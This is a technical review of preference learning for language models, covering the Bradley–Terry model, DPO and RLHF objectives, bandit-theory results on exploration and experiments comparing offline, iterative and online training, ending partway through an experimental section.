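# Does active exploration improve preference learning in language models? The experimental evidence

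## How preference data are collected and what exploration changes

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses. A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The labeller may be a person, or a reward model or language model used in place of people, and each pick is called a preference label. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT.

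Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as one part of post-training, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. The newest part is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

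Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that labels are the expensive part of preference learning, especially when only experts can judge the responses. Many labels also provide very little information. If two responses differ only slightly in wording, the labeller's choice between them is nearly random. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) use "active exploration" for any attempt to get more information from labels by tailoring what the labeller sees. They use "passive exploration" for the ordinary practice of labelling pairs that a language model happened to produce.

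### The training loop

The loop starts with a prompt from a large collection. A language model generates two or more responses, and two of them go to the labeller, which picks one. That choice is then used in an update step. Dwaracherla and colleagues worked in batches of 32 prompts, so each round produced 32 choices, or one bit per pair. Because a pair of responses can run to hundreds of words and yields only one bit, the choice of which pair to label might matter a good deal.

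Classic RLHF first fits a reward model to labelled pairs of responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

Methods also differ in how often they collect new labels. Many developers collect all the labels before training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, collected new ones at every training step. Each time, the current version of a small PaLM 2 model generated two responses, a much larger PaLM 2 model judged them, and the small model was updated on the result. They used an AI labeller because human labels would have been far too expensive at that rate.

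### From labels to a trained model

Training needs a bridge from one-bit choices to a quantity it can maximise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that a larger lead in reward means a more frequent win:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

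Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers the first. The reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

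Labels that follow this formula are noisy. When Dwaracherla and colleagues drew two labels for the same pair from their simulated labeller, the two matched only about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance about the rewards themselves, but not the randomness in the labeller's choices. Once a reward model correctly predicts a 50–50 split for a pair, further labels on that pair are wasted, even though each outcome is still uncertain.

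To fit a reward model, developers look for the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data.

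The language model then trains towards high reward, minus a charge for drifting away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The language model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The prompts come from the collection $\mathcal{X}$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge.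 The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was fitted on, and because without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, and its shape matters for exploration:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

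with $\pi^*$ the best attainable language model and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on reward. With $\beta = 1$, a reward lead of 1 makes a response 2.7 times likelier relative to its rival than it was before. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Guo and colleagues used for DPO, the factor is about 22,000. So a small $\beta$ lets the final model favour responses that the reference model produced very rarely, provided that training ever finds out they are good. A model that learns only from its own samples may not find out.

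DPO comes from running the same equation backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

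where $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. This is the reward-model loss again, with $s_\theta$ in the place of $r_\phi$. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger when the current model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The quantity $s_\theta(x,y)$ acts as an implicit reward, and some selection rules use it in place of a reward model's score. Nothing in the loss refers to where the pairs came from. The same formula serves for a dataset that someone else collected two years ago and for responses that the model generated a second ago.

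### The contextual dueling bandit

Theorists already had a framework for this kind of learning, the bandit problem. It is a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs, where each try reveals something only about the arm tried. In a dueling bandit, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009, the learner tries two arms each round and sees only which one won. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context, information that arrives before the choice and affects which arm is best. In its web search example, the query is the context, two candidate rankings of results are the arms, and the user's behaviour shows which ranking did better.

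*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes preference learning in language models as a bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the two responses are the arms being compared, and the only feedback is a label marking which response was preferred. The label doesn't include a score for either response, the size of the difference between them, or any information about responses that weren't compared. The main practical difference from a textbook bandit is the number of arms, since every possible text is one. Active methods therefore usually generate a pool of perhaps a few dozen responses to the prompt and apply a selection rule to that pool.

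The translation also shows that data collection can have two different goals. If a company collects labels from users of a live chatbot, every response it shows matters, and the natural measure is regret, the total amount by which the responses tried fall short of the best available ones. If it pays annotators, only the final model matters, so a bad response does no harm and may be worth showing if the comparison is informative. Liu and colleagues concentrate on the paid-annotator case and find that the two goals favour different selection rules.

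The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a single score, which rules out a population of users preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles can occur even when each individual is consistent, so Dudík and colleagues deliberately avoided assuming that preferences are consistent. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated labellers draw their labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so experiments with them test exploration on preferences that are somewhat more consistent than those of real annotators.

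### What an experiment can change

An experiment on preference learning can change which model generates the responses, which pair goes to the labeller, which prompts go to the labeller, and whether the training loss includes an exploration bonus. "Online" refers to the first of these, and "active" refers to the other three. Papers often change several at once and report one number, so it is useful to distinguish them.

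Offline, iterative and online training differ in which model generates the responses. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally defines the two extremes, offline and online. In its offline setting, every response comes from the starting model, so nothing learned during training affects the data. In its online setting, each round's responses come from a model fitted to the labels from all earlier rounds. In both settings, the KL penalty is measured against the original reference model rather than the previous round's model.

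Iterative training lies between offline and online training, and how close it is to either varies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared all three using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its iterative version switched to a fresh model after every 400 batches of 64 labels, or 25,600 labels, while its online version updated after every batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that methods that collect data in batches between updates are, strictly, only partially online.

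Online training collects labels on responses sampled from the current model, without selecting among them. Guo and colleagues, for example, sampled two responses and had both judged. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as passive exploration and distinguishes two problems. The first is a shortage of on-policy data, where the labels concern responses that the model no longer produces. The second is poor coverage, where the starting model produces the best response so rarely that no labeller ever sees it. Sampling from the current model fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

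The most common form of active exploration is choosing which pair of responses to label. In both the online and active versions tested by Asghari and colleagues, the current model generated 16 responses to each prompt. The online version sent a random two to the labeller. The active version sent the pair whose outcome an ensemble of 100 reward estimates disagreed on most, a rule known as infomax. One prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative in sentiment. The ensemble disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which leave a labeller nothing to decide because they give the same answer. It disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers.

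Active selection does not require online training. Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt from a fixed Gemini Nano model and trained only the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues built their candidate pools from 30 open-weight models, chose pairs with various selection rules, and then trained a separate model on each resulting dataset. Both experiments provide evidence about selection rules, but they cannot show what those rules add when the responses come from a model that is improving.

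Active methods can select prompts as well as response pairs, and the one that Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) test in *Random Is Hard to Beat* selects both. It first keeps the prompts on which the current model's responses vary most, as measured by entropy, and then selects the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A difference from random selection could come from either step.

An exploration bonus changes the data less directly than a rule that picks from a pool. XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model. This pushes the language model towards less familiar responses, which are then sent for labelling. Besides this "one-line change", XPO as Xie and colleagues define it also pairs one response from the current model with one from the reference model, whereas plain online DPO takes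 both from the current model.

| Method | Responses come from | Pair | Prompts | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | Starting model | Random | Not chosen | No |
| Online DPO, Guo and colleagues | Current model | Random | Not chosen | No |
| Reward-model experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fixed model | Chosen from 100 | Not chosen | No |
| Online version, Asghari and colleagues | Current model | Random two of 16 | Not chosen | No |
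| Active version, Asghari and colleagues | Current model | Chosen two of 16 | Not chosen | No |
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | Current and reference models | Random | Not chosen | Yes |
| Active method, Oh and colleagues | Current model | Chosen | Chosen | No |
| ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues | 30 open-weight models | Chosen | Not chosen | No |

The table omits many details. For instance, the active method of Liu and colleagues also trains the language model on extra labels that its own ensemble supplies without further annotation. A passive method gets such labels only if the experimenters provide them.

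### Two ways to state a gain

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. Guo and colleagues count the judge's verdicts, while Dwaracherla and colleagues average the judge's probability of preferring the trained model, which estimates the same thing with less random variation. Asghari and colleagues use the starting model as the baseline, while Liu and colleagues use a set of reference answers, so their win rates are not comparable. The precision of a win rate depends on the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and yes-or-no verdicts, a win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

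Label efficiency compares how many labels two methods need to reach the same performance. On a graph of win rate against number of labels, it is the horizontal gap between the two methods' curves, and the difference in win rate is the vertical gap. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same result.

Asghari and colleagues fitted their win rates with curves of the form $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, where $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ sets the curve's position and $b$ sets its steepness. As an invented example, suppose that random pairs follow such a curve with $a = 4.08$ and $b = 0.0655$, and that any number of chosen pairs gives the same win rate as five times as many random pairs.

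| Labels | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 10,000 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 50,000 | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| 250,000 | 75.7% | 78.1% |

With 10,000 labels, chosen pairs are 3 points better than random pairs. Chosen pairs also reach 70% with 2,000 labels, a fifth of the 10,000 that random pairs need. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second makes the improvement sound larger.

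The factor of 5 is due in large part to how flat the random-pair curve is. A fivefold increase in labels removes only a tenth of that curve's remaining distance to 100%, so a small vertical gap between the two curves corresponds to a large horizontal one. If a fivefold increase removed half the distance, the same 3-point gap at 10,000 labels would mean that exploration reduced the labels needed by a factor of about 1.3. Once the random-pair curve levels off completely below the other, the ratio has no finite value.

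Converting win-rate gaps into label savings also magnifies measurement error. On the invented curve, a gap of 2 points at 10,000 labels would mean about 2.9 times fewer labels, and a gap of 4 points about 8.9 times fewer. A sample of 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts can easily produce an error of one point, which is enough to turn a threefold saving into a fivefold one, or a fivefold saving into a ninefold one. Win-rate gaps, on the other hand, can make a large saving look small. A gain of 3 points can look trivial even where achieving it by ordinary means would require 40,000 more labels.

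The meaning of a reported gain depends on the comparison method. Asghari and colleagues report that their active version matched, with fewer than 20,000 labels, what offline training achieved with 200,000. That tenfold reduction reflects two changes, from a fixed model to a continually updated one and from random pairs to chosen ones. Only a comparison with their online version, which picks two of 16 responses at random, can separate the effects. Liu and colleagues found that active exploration needed 2 to 5 times fewer labels than passive online training. Oh and colleagues also compared against random pairs from the current model, using newer models and the same label budget on both sides, and found no consistent improvement in win rate. The tenfold figure cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how much a chosen pair adds over a random pair from the same current model.

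## What bandit theory predicts

The benefit of choosing pairs instead of sampling them at random should depend on what random sampling misses. Theorists have calculated this benefit for simplified versions of preference learning, in which labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and every update finds the best fit to the data. In their results, the benefit depends mostly on how often the reference model produces good responses and on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

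### Coverage and β

The theorems concern the training objective from the previous section, $J_\beta(\pi)$, which is the average reward of a language model $\pi$ minus the KL penalty. A trained model's shortfall is how far its $J_\beta$ falls below that of the best attainable model, $\pi^*$.

Labels on the reference model's responses give little evidence about a response that it almost never produces, even if the trained model would produce it constantly. Xie and colleagues put a limit on this mismatch. They assume that no candidate model $\pi$ raises or lowers the probability of any response by more than a factor of $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$:

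$$\left|\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{\beta}$$

For models that have the same exponential form as the objective's exact solution, they expect $V_{\max}$ to be at most roughly the range of the rewards. With $V_{\max} = 1$, the limit on the factor is as follows.

| β | Largest change in a response's probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times |
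| 0.1 | about 22,000 times |
| 0.05 | about 485 million times |

Halving β squares the limit. A reward range of 1 is also modest, since the best response then beats the worst only 73% of the time. With a range of 5, the best response wins 99.3% of the time, and the limit at β = 0.1 is about $5\times10^{21}$.

A better offline algorithm cannot avoid this problem. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives lower bounds on the error that every method must have on some problem instance. With $S$ prompts, $A$ responses and $n$ data points, this error is at least of order $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ until $n$ reaches roughly $SAC/\beta^2$, and at least of order $SAC/(\beta n)$ after that. $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best model, and it can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

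### The XPO theorem

An online learner can do better because it can change where its responses come from. Xie and colleagues measure the room for improvement with the coverability coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{x,y}\;\frac{d^{\pi}(x,y)}{\mu(x,y)}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate models, $d^\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ arrives and model $\pi$ answers it with $y$, and $\mu$ is any distribution over prompts and responses. The coefficient describes how well the best possible data source would cover every candidate at once. If there are only two candidates, an even mixture of them covers both and the coefficient is at most 2. If there are $K$ possible responses to each prompt, sampling them uniformly gives at most $K$. Using the reference model as the source gives at most $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, so coverability is never worse than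 the table's figures and can be much better.

XPO is the method that adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The theorem about it assumes Bradley–Terry labels, rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the limit on probability ratios above, and a set of candidates that includes $\pi^*$. If the bonus has the right weight, then after $T$ labels the best of the models produced along the way, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

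$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. For a fixed reward range, reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of labels proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

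The number of labels doesn't include the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, so it grows as β shrinks only if coverability also grows. But the theorem assumes that each update finds the exact minimum of XPO's loss. The bonus makes that minimum hard to find in general, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as β approaches zero.

### Where online DPO gets stuck

Xie and colleagues show that a bonus can be necessary by constructing a problem with one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a mediocre one with reward 1/2. The reference model gives the good response with probability $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The two candidate models are the reference model and $\pi^*$.

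Online DPO starts by sampling two responses from the reference model. Both are usually the mediocre one, so the labeller compares a response with itself. The two implicit rewards in the DPO loss then cancel for any model, so both candidate models have a loss of $\log 2$. Because the data cannot distinguish the candidates, training may return the reference model again, in which case the next round starts from the same model.

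A round goes this way with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so the chance that all of the first $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds do is roughly 1 in 3. In that case the model's shortfall stays at 1/8 or more for $T = \tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labels, a number exponential in $1/\beta$. Iterative and offline DPO fail in the same way.

XPO avoids this failure because its bonus breaks the tie in favour of $\pi^*$. The bonus lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model, which here are nearly always the mediocre one. At β = 0.05, $\pi^*$ gives the good response more than 99.9% of the time. As Xie and colleagues point out, coverability in this problem is at most 2, so their theorem proves a separation between the two methods. The example is an easy case for the bonus, though, because with two candidates there is only one alternative to explore, whereas a language model has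 a vast number of unfamiliar responses, most of them bad.

The exponential bound is large only when β is small relative to the gap in reward. With a gap of 1/2, the proof guarantees that online DPO stays stuck for 134,000 labels at β = 0.01 but only 6 at β = 0.05, and the result doesn't apply at β = 0.1. If the good response led by 5 instead, the same argument would give 134,000 labels at β = 0.1, for a good response that the reference model produces about 4 times in a million.

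### Greedy sampling

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their method has no bonus. In each round it fits a reward model to all the labels so far and computes the language model that would be optimal if that reward model were right. It then samples one response from that language model and the other from the reference model. They prove that regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, grows only in proportion to $\log T$. In ordinary bandit problems without a KL penalty, the worst-case regret of even the best method grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

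The KL penalty helps in two ways. It keeps every possible optimal model within a bounded factor of the reference model, so each response retains some probability and the data eventually cover everything. It also makes small mistakes cheap. If $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, Wu and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]$$

where the average is over responses from a model in between the estimated optimum and the true one. (Since labels reveal only differences in reward, they first remove any constant offset between $\hat r$ and $r$.) Because the error is squared, halving it cuts this bound to a quarter. If the squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ labels, the total over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$.

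All of this holds for a fixed β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof gives a regret of at most

$$\frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,d\,\log(N T/\delta)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward models and $d$, the eluder dimension, measures how many times new data can surprise the learner. The constant in front is about 80 at β = 1 and about 53 billion at β = 0.1. Since the shortfall in any one round is at most 2, a regret bound of 53 billion promises nothing until there are tens of billions of labels.

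The two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues show that passive sampling can need exponentially many labels as β shrinks. Wu and colleagues' upper bound on the labels greedy sampling needs is also exponential, but much larger.

| β | Labels for which online DPO can stay stuck | Constant in the greedy regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.02 | 259 | 1 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 8 × 10⁸⁹ |

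The gap between the columns is enormous, and the true value for greedy sampling could fall anywhere within it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations, which used six responses and a linear reward, don't settle the question because they covered only β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At β = 1, greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret than methods with a bonus.

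A bonus can remove the exponential factor, at least when the learner observes rewards directly. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less. With $K$ arms, the method's regret is proportional to $K/\beta$, up to powers of $\log T$, once $T$ exceeds about $K/\beta^2$. Before that, regret grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, much as in a bandit without a penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,000 possible responses, the threshold is about 100,000 rounds. Many preference-learning experiments stop well before that, so the $\sqrt{T}$ growth may be the relevant one for them.

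### Bonuses that lead to uninformative comparisons

A badly designed exploration bonus can be worse than none. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) examined three methods that, like XPO, favour responses whose reward might be high. They found that these methods can keep collecting labels for one comparison when the uncertainty is about another.

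VPO, a method from Cen and colleagues, samples both responses from the current model and adds a bonus that favours responses that might be much better than those of a fixed comparison model. Li and Yan give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and a reference model that produces each a third of the time. The comparison model mostly gives the best response. If the first pair doesn't include that response, the most optimistic reading of the data is that the other two are far better than it. VPO then samples those two almost exclusively and learns only how they compare with each other. Its shortfall stays at 1/2 or more for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds with probability at least 16%, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the method allows. For $r_{\max} = 1$ and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds, even though a random pair from the reference model includes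 the best response more than half the time.

XPO and a similar method, SELM, draw one response from the current model and, in the versions that Li and Yan analyse, the other from the reference model. This can waste labels when the reference model is poor. Suppose that the reference model nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and that the two candidates for the best response have rewards 8 and 6. Both candidates beat the reference response more than 99.7% of the time, so the labels barely distinguish them. For large samples, the variance of an estimated reward gap $\Delta$ is $(e^{\Delta}+2+e^{-\Delta})/n$ after $n$ labels on that pair. By this formula, estimating the gap between the candidates equally precisely takes about 700 times as many labels if each is compared with the reference response as it does if they are compared with each other.

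Li and Yan prove that the second problem can last for a number of rounds exponential in $r_{\max}$. They guarantee only a shortfall of 0.01 with probability 1/64, but this is enough to show that part of the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the XPO theorem reflects a real limitation of that sampling scheme. Xie and colleagues had called exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. In a setting with one prompt and a fixed list of responses, Li and Yan avoid it by comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model. But regret then grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ for small β but faster for large β. They conjecture that some increase of this kind is unavoidable.

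### Low regret or the best final model

Most of these theorems bound regret, while a developer who pays annotators wants a good model at the end. If total regret after $T$ rounds is $R$, the average shortfall per round is $R/T$, and at least one of the models along the way falls short by no more than that. The XPO theorem comes from this kind of argument. A method with low regret therefore also finds a good model, but it may use more labels than necessary.

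A chatbot might have a reliable answer with reward 2 and an untested one with a 10% chance of reward 3 and a 90% chance of reward 0. Showing a user the untested answer loses 1.7 in reward on average. If it turns out to be better, each later use gains 1, so the expected gain is 0.1 per later use. Even if a single trial revealed the untested answer's reward, the expected gain would exceed the loss only with more than 17 later uses. With a paid annotator, the loss of 1.7 doesn't matter, and the untested answer is the obvious one to compare with the reliable one.

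The goals also diverge late in training. A method whose regret grows as $\log T$ can try a clearly inferior response only about $\log T$ times. Going from 1,000 labels to 1,000,000 only doubles that number, so nearly all the extra labels go to the response the method already ranks highest. With paid annotators, it would be better to split the labels between the two highest-ranked responses, since the final model should give whichever of them is better.

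This affects the choice of selection rule. Double Thompson sampling picks the best response under each of two plausible reward models, so both responses could plausibly be the best and neither is likely to be terrible, which suits live users. But as the reward models come to agree, they pick the same response, and comparing a response with itself provides no information. Infomax picks the pair whose outcome the reward models disagree about most, regardless of the responses' quality. It suits a developer who wants a reward model that is accurate everywhere, but it may use labels to rank two poor responses, which doesn't help to find the best one.

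### Bounds are not forecasts

An upper bound limits how badly a method can do, but the method usually does far better. The bound in the XPO theorem includes $\log|\Pi|$, which is about 100 billion if $\Pi$ contains every setting of nine billion 16-bit weights. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would then take around ten trillion labels, before counting the other factors. Asghari and colleagues saw large improvements in a model of that size with fewer than 20,000 labels.

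For the same reason, a smaller upper bound for one method doesn't prove that it performs better than another. A lower bound is firmer evidence of a difficulty, but it applies only to the problem the theorist constructed, which may be very different from ordinary prompts.

In the theorems, exploration is also a way to reach responses that the current model rarely produces. Many practical methods instead choose from a pool of candidates that the current model has generated. If a good response has a small probability $p$, a random pair includes it with probability about $2p$, and a pool of 16 includes it with probability about $16p$. Choosing from the pool can therefore make labels on that response at most eight times as frequent, which helps but cannot reduce an exponential number of labels to a small one. A selection rule can also avoid pairs that teach little, but this too is an improvement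 by some factor.

### Five predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the theorems, and they go somewhat further than the proofs do.

1. Exploration helps most when the reference model rarely produces good responses and β is small relative to the gaps in reward. The advantage over passive sampling should grow as either condition becomes more extreme. An experiment that found the same advantage at β = 1 and β = 0.01, on prompts where good responses are rare, would contradict this.

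2. Otherwise, random pairs from the current model do nearly as well as chosen ones. This is the least secure of the five, because the greedy-sampling theorem concerns how regret grows and leaves room for a sizeable constant factor. A large saving in labels on prompts that the reference model already answers well would count against it.

3. The gains shrink as base models improve, if the prompts stay the same. A 95% chance of seeing a response with probability $p$ takes about $3/p$ samples, which is 30,000 for a response that appears once in 10,000 samples and 60 for one that appears once in 20. If a better base model makes good responses more common in this way, there is less left for exploration to find. Harder prompts could restore the gains.

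4. The best selection rule depends on the goal. Rules should rank differently when experimenters measure the quality of the responses shown during training, the quality of the final model, or the accuracy of the reward model. One rule that won on all three measures across many tasks would contradict this.

5. If the error of both methods falls as one over the square root of the number of labels, exploration saves a constant factor. Suppose that the passive method's shortfall after $n$ labels is $a/\sqrt{n}$ and the active method's is $b/\sqrt{n}$. To reach the same shortfall, the passive method needs $(a/b)^2$ times as many labels, whatever the target. If $b$ is half of $a$, the saving is fourfold at 1,000 labels and still fourfold at 1,000,000. The same holds for any other power of $n$ that the two methods share. A saving that kept growing with the number of labels would mean that the errors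 fall at different rates, or that the passive method has levelled off because it never sees some of the good responses.

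## Experiments that compare offline, iterative and online training

Most active methods are additions to online training, so their gains add to what a model learns from labels on its own fresh responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured that passive effect most carefully, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same original preference labels in the online and offline arms and changed only the source of the training responses.

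### Same labels, different responses

Tang and colleagues used T5 models, an older Google family, on four tasks with public human labels: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For each task, they fitted an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model to the human labels and used it to relabel every pair of responses. From then on, they used the golden model in place of human labellers and treated its judgements as correct.

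The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter language model directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first used those pairs to train a preference model of the same size, which takes two responses together and predicts which one wins. The language model then generated two responses to each prompt, the preference model picked one, and training continued on the labelled pair. Over 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, this produced 128,000 new labelled pairs with no new labels from the golden model.

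Both arms used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO's. It penalises the squared distance between a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, and the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probability ratios. The online arm used a β of 0.1, so its target was 5. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens.

It isn't obvious that the online arm should win, because both arms got all their information about the golden model's preferences from the same set of labels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an online learner receives true rewards that an offline learner never gets. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, describes the general puzzle: sampling from the model creates no new information, and passing labels through a reward model can only lose some.

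Tang and colleagues compared the arms at equal KL divergence from the starting model. A model's performance depends heavily on how far it has moved from its start, and it moves further when it trains for longer or with a weaker penalty. Differences between two models after the same number of steps could therefore mostly reflect how far each had moved. The researchers measured win rates on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge, against a strong baseline trained online on the golden model's verdicts.

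In both arms the win rate rose with distance and then fell, because each arm was optimising an imperfect stand-in for the golden model. At the same distance the online arm was generally better, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The margin was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tuning can't explain the online arm's advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths for the offline arm but only one fixed configuration for the online arm.

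### Tests of the cause

One possible cause is that online data is more varied, since an online run generates responses from thousands of successive versions of the model, while an offline dataset is fixed. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the responses and labels from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training in the original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model, the data and the updates are the same. In random order, the new model gets the same data, but at any given moment most of the responses are unlike what it would write itself. On most tasks, training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset.

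This result rules out better labels, as well as variety, as the explanation. The shuffled run also used the preference model's labels, so it would have shared any advantage they had over the original labels. It lacked only the match between the responses and the model's state at the time it trained on them.

The match doesn't have to be exact, since performance stayed the same when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data a little and fell substantially only with heavier shuffling. Chat Arena was an exception to the main result, since even fully shuffled data brought the offline model much closer to the online one.

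Another possible cause is that the offline responses were poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs from the final online models, which had very high win rates, and had the golden model label those pairs directly. Even after they tuned the learning rate and trained for 20,000 steps, the resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model.

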